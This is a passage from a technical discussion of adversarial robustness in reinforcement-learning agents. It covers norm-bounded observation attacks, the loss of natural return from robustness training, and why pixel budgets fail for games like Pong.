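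r_i(s) = (κ − |g_i(s)|) / M_i(s)

Here g_i measures how quickly the policy's expected advantage changes with input i, and M_i accounts for how that rate changes. The constant κ grows with the loss the user will tolerate. If κ is 0.5 and M_i is 2, an input with g_i = 0.1 may change by 0.2, while one with g_i = 0.4 may change by only 0.05. These limits are easier to interpret than a single epsilon, but they depend on the policy. Two agents would therefore face different attacks and could not be compared as simply as under a norm bound.

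A third argument, which Andam and colleagues also make, is that norm bounds model sensor error. These bounds suit a sensor with a known maximum error, such as a gyroscope, better than a camera that someone has knocked out of position.

There is some evidence that norm-bounded training can also protect against random errors and an unfamiliar attack, as long as the changes stay within a similar range. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* reports tests of defended controllers on a driving task with errors of up to 0.10. Under random errors, the safety cost was 48 for the undefended controller and between 0.1 and 15 for controllers with adversarial training. Under the demonstration-guided attack, the adversarially trained controllers had costs of 65 to 72, compared with about 97 for the undefended one. One version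 of the SA-PPO penalty cut the cost to 0.8.

### The price in natural return

Supporters can also point to robust agents that gained natural return, such as the SA-PPO agents in Humanoid.

Other results show a substantial loss of performance when there is no attack. In Overcooked, RADIAL scored 20% to 45% below the ordinary agent, though the ordinary agent's extra training may explain part of the gap. In a drone task from the demonstration-guided study, the penalty that reduced safety violations also lowered the attack-free return from 1,137 to 553.

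Published comparisons may understate how much robustness training reduces natural return. In their re-test of six defences, Andam and colleagues first discarded agents with poor natural return and then chose the most robust of the rest. This is a sensible way to find a usable agent, but it leaves out the training settings that reduced natural return the most.

Natural return doesn't always fall, but the gains may have little to do with norm bounds. BAT raised natural return in all six kitchens without using a norm bound. Penalties can also stabilize the training of a noisy method such as PPO, which may explain the gain in Humanoid.

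### Would a larger budget be enough?

A larger budget covers some natural changes. Brightening every pixel by 20 grey levels falls within a budget of 25/255. Wu and Vorobeychik's Pong agent won every point against the attacks they tried at that budget. But moving an object even slightly changes some pixels by much more than the budget allows.

Suppose a Pong ball has a grey value of 236 and the background a value of 90. The paddle should move up in a state where the ball is at the top of the screen, and down in a state where the ball is near the bottom. The two images differ by 146 grey levels wherever either ball appears, and are otherwise identical. An l_infinity budget of 146/255 therefore allows either image to be changed into the other. An agent that kept the same action under every change within that budget would have to make the same move in both states.

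The problem begins at half that budget, 73/255, where an attacker can turn both images into the same picture, with a faint ball of grey value 163 in each place. An agent without memory can't tell which state it is in, so any move it chooses will be wrong in one of them.

Under the l_2 norm, the conflict arises even sooner. If the game's ball covers four pixels, moving it changes eight pixels by 146/255 each, which gives an l_2 norm of about 1.6. Changing all 7,056 pixels of the frame by 5/255 gives almost the same norm. An l_2 bound large enough to allow this faint noise therefore also comes close to allowing a frame with the ball somewhere else.

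Training on the expected changes is more promising when the right action stays the same. The SHIFT paper describes retraining DMBP's diffusion model on randomly rotated and shifted frames. In Pong, the agent then scored 20 under a 3-degree rotation and 18.8 under a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other. Both of Korkmaz's defended agents had lost nearly every point under these changes. When a change makes one situation look like another, the agent needs information the attacker hasn't altered, such as a second sensor or a reliable memory of earlier frames.
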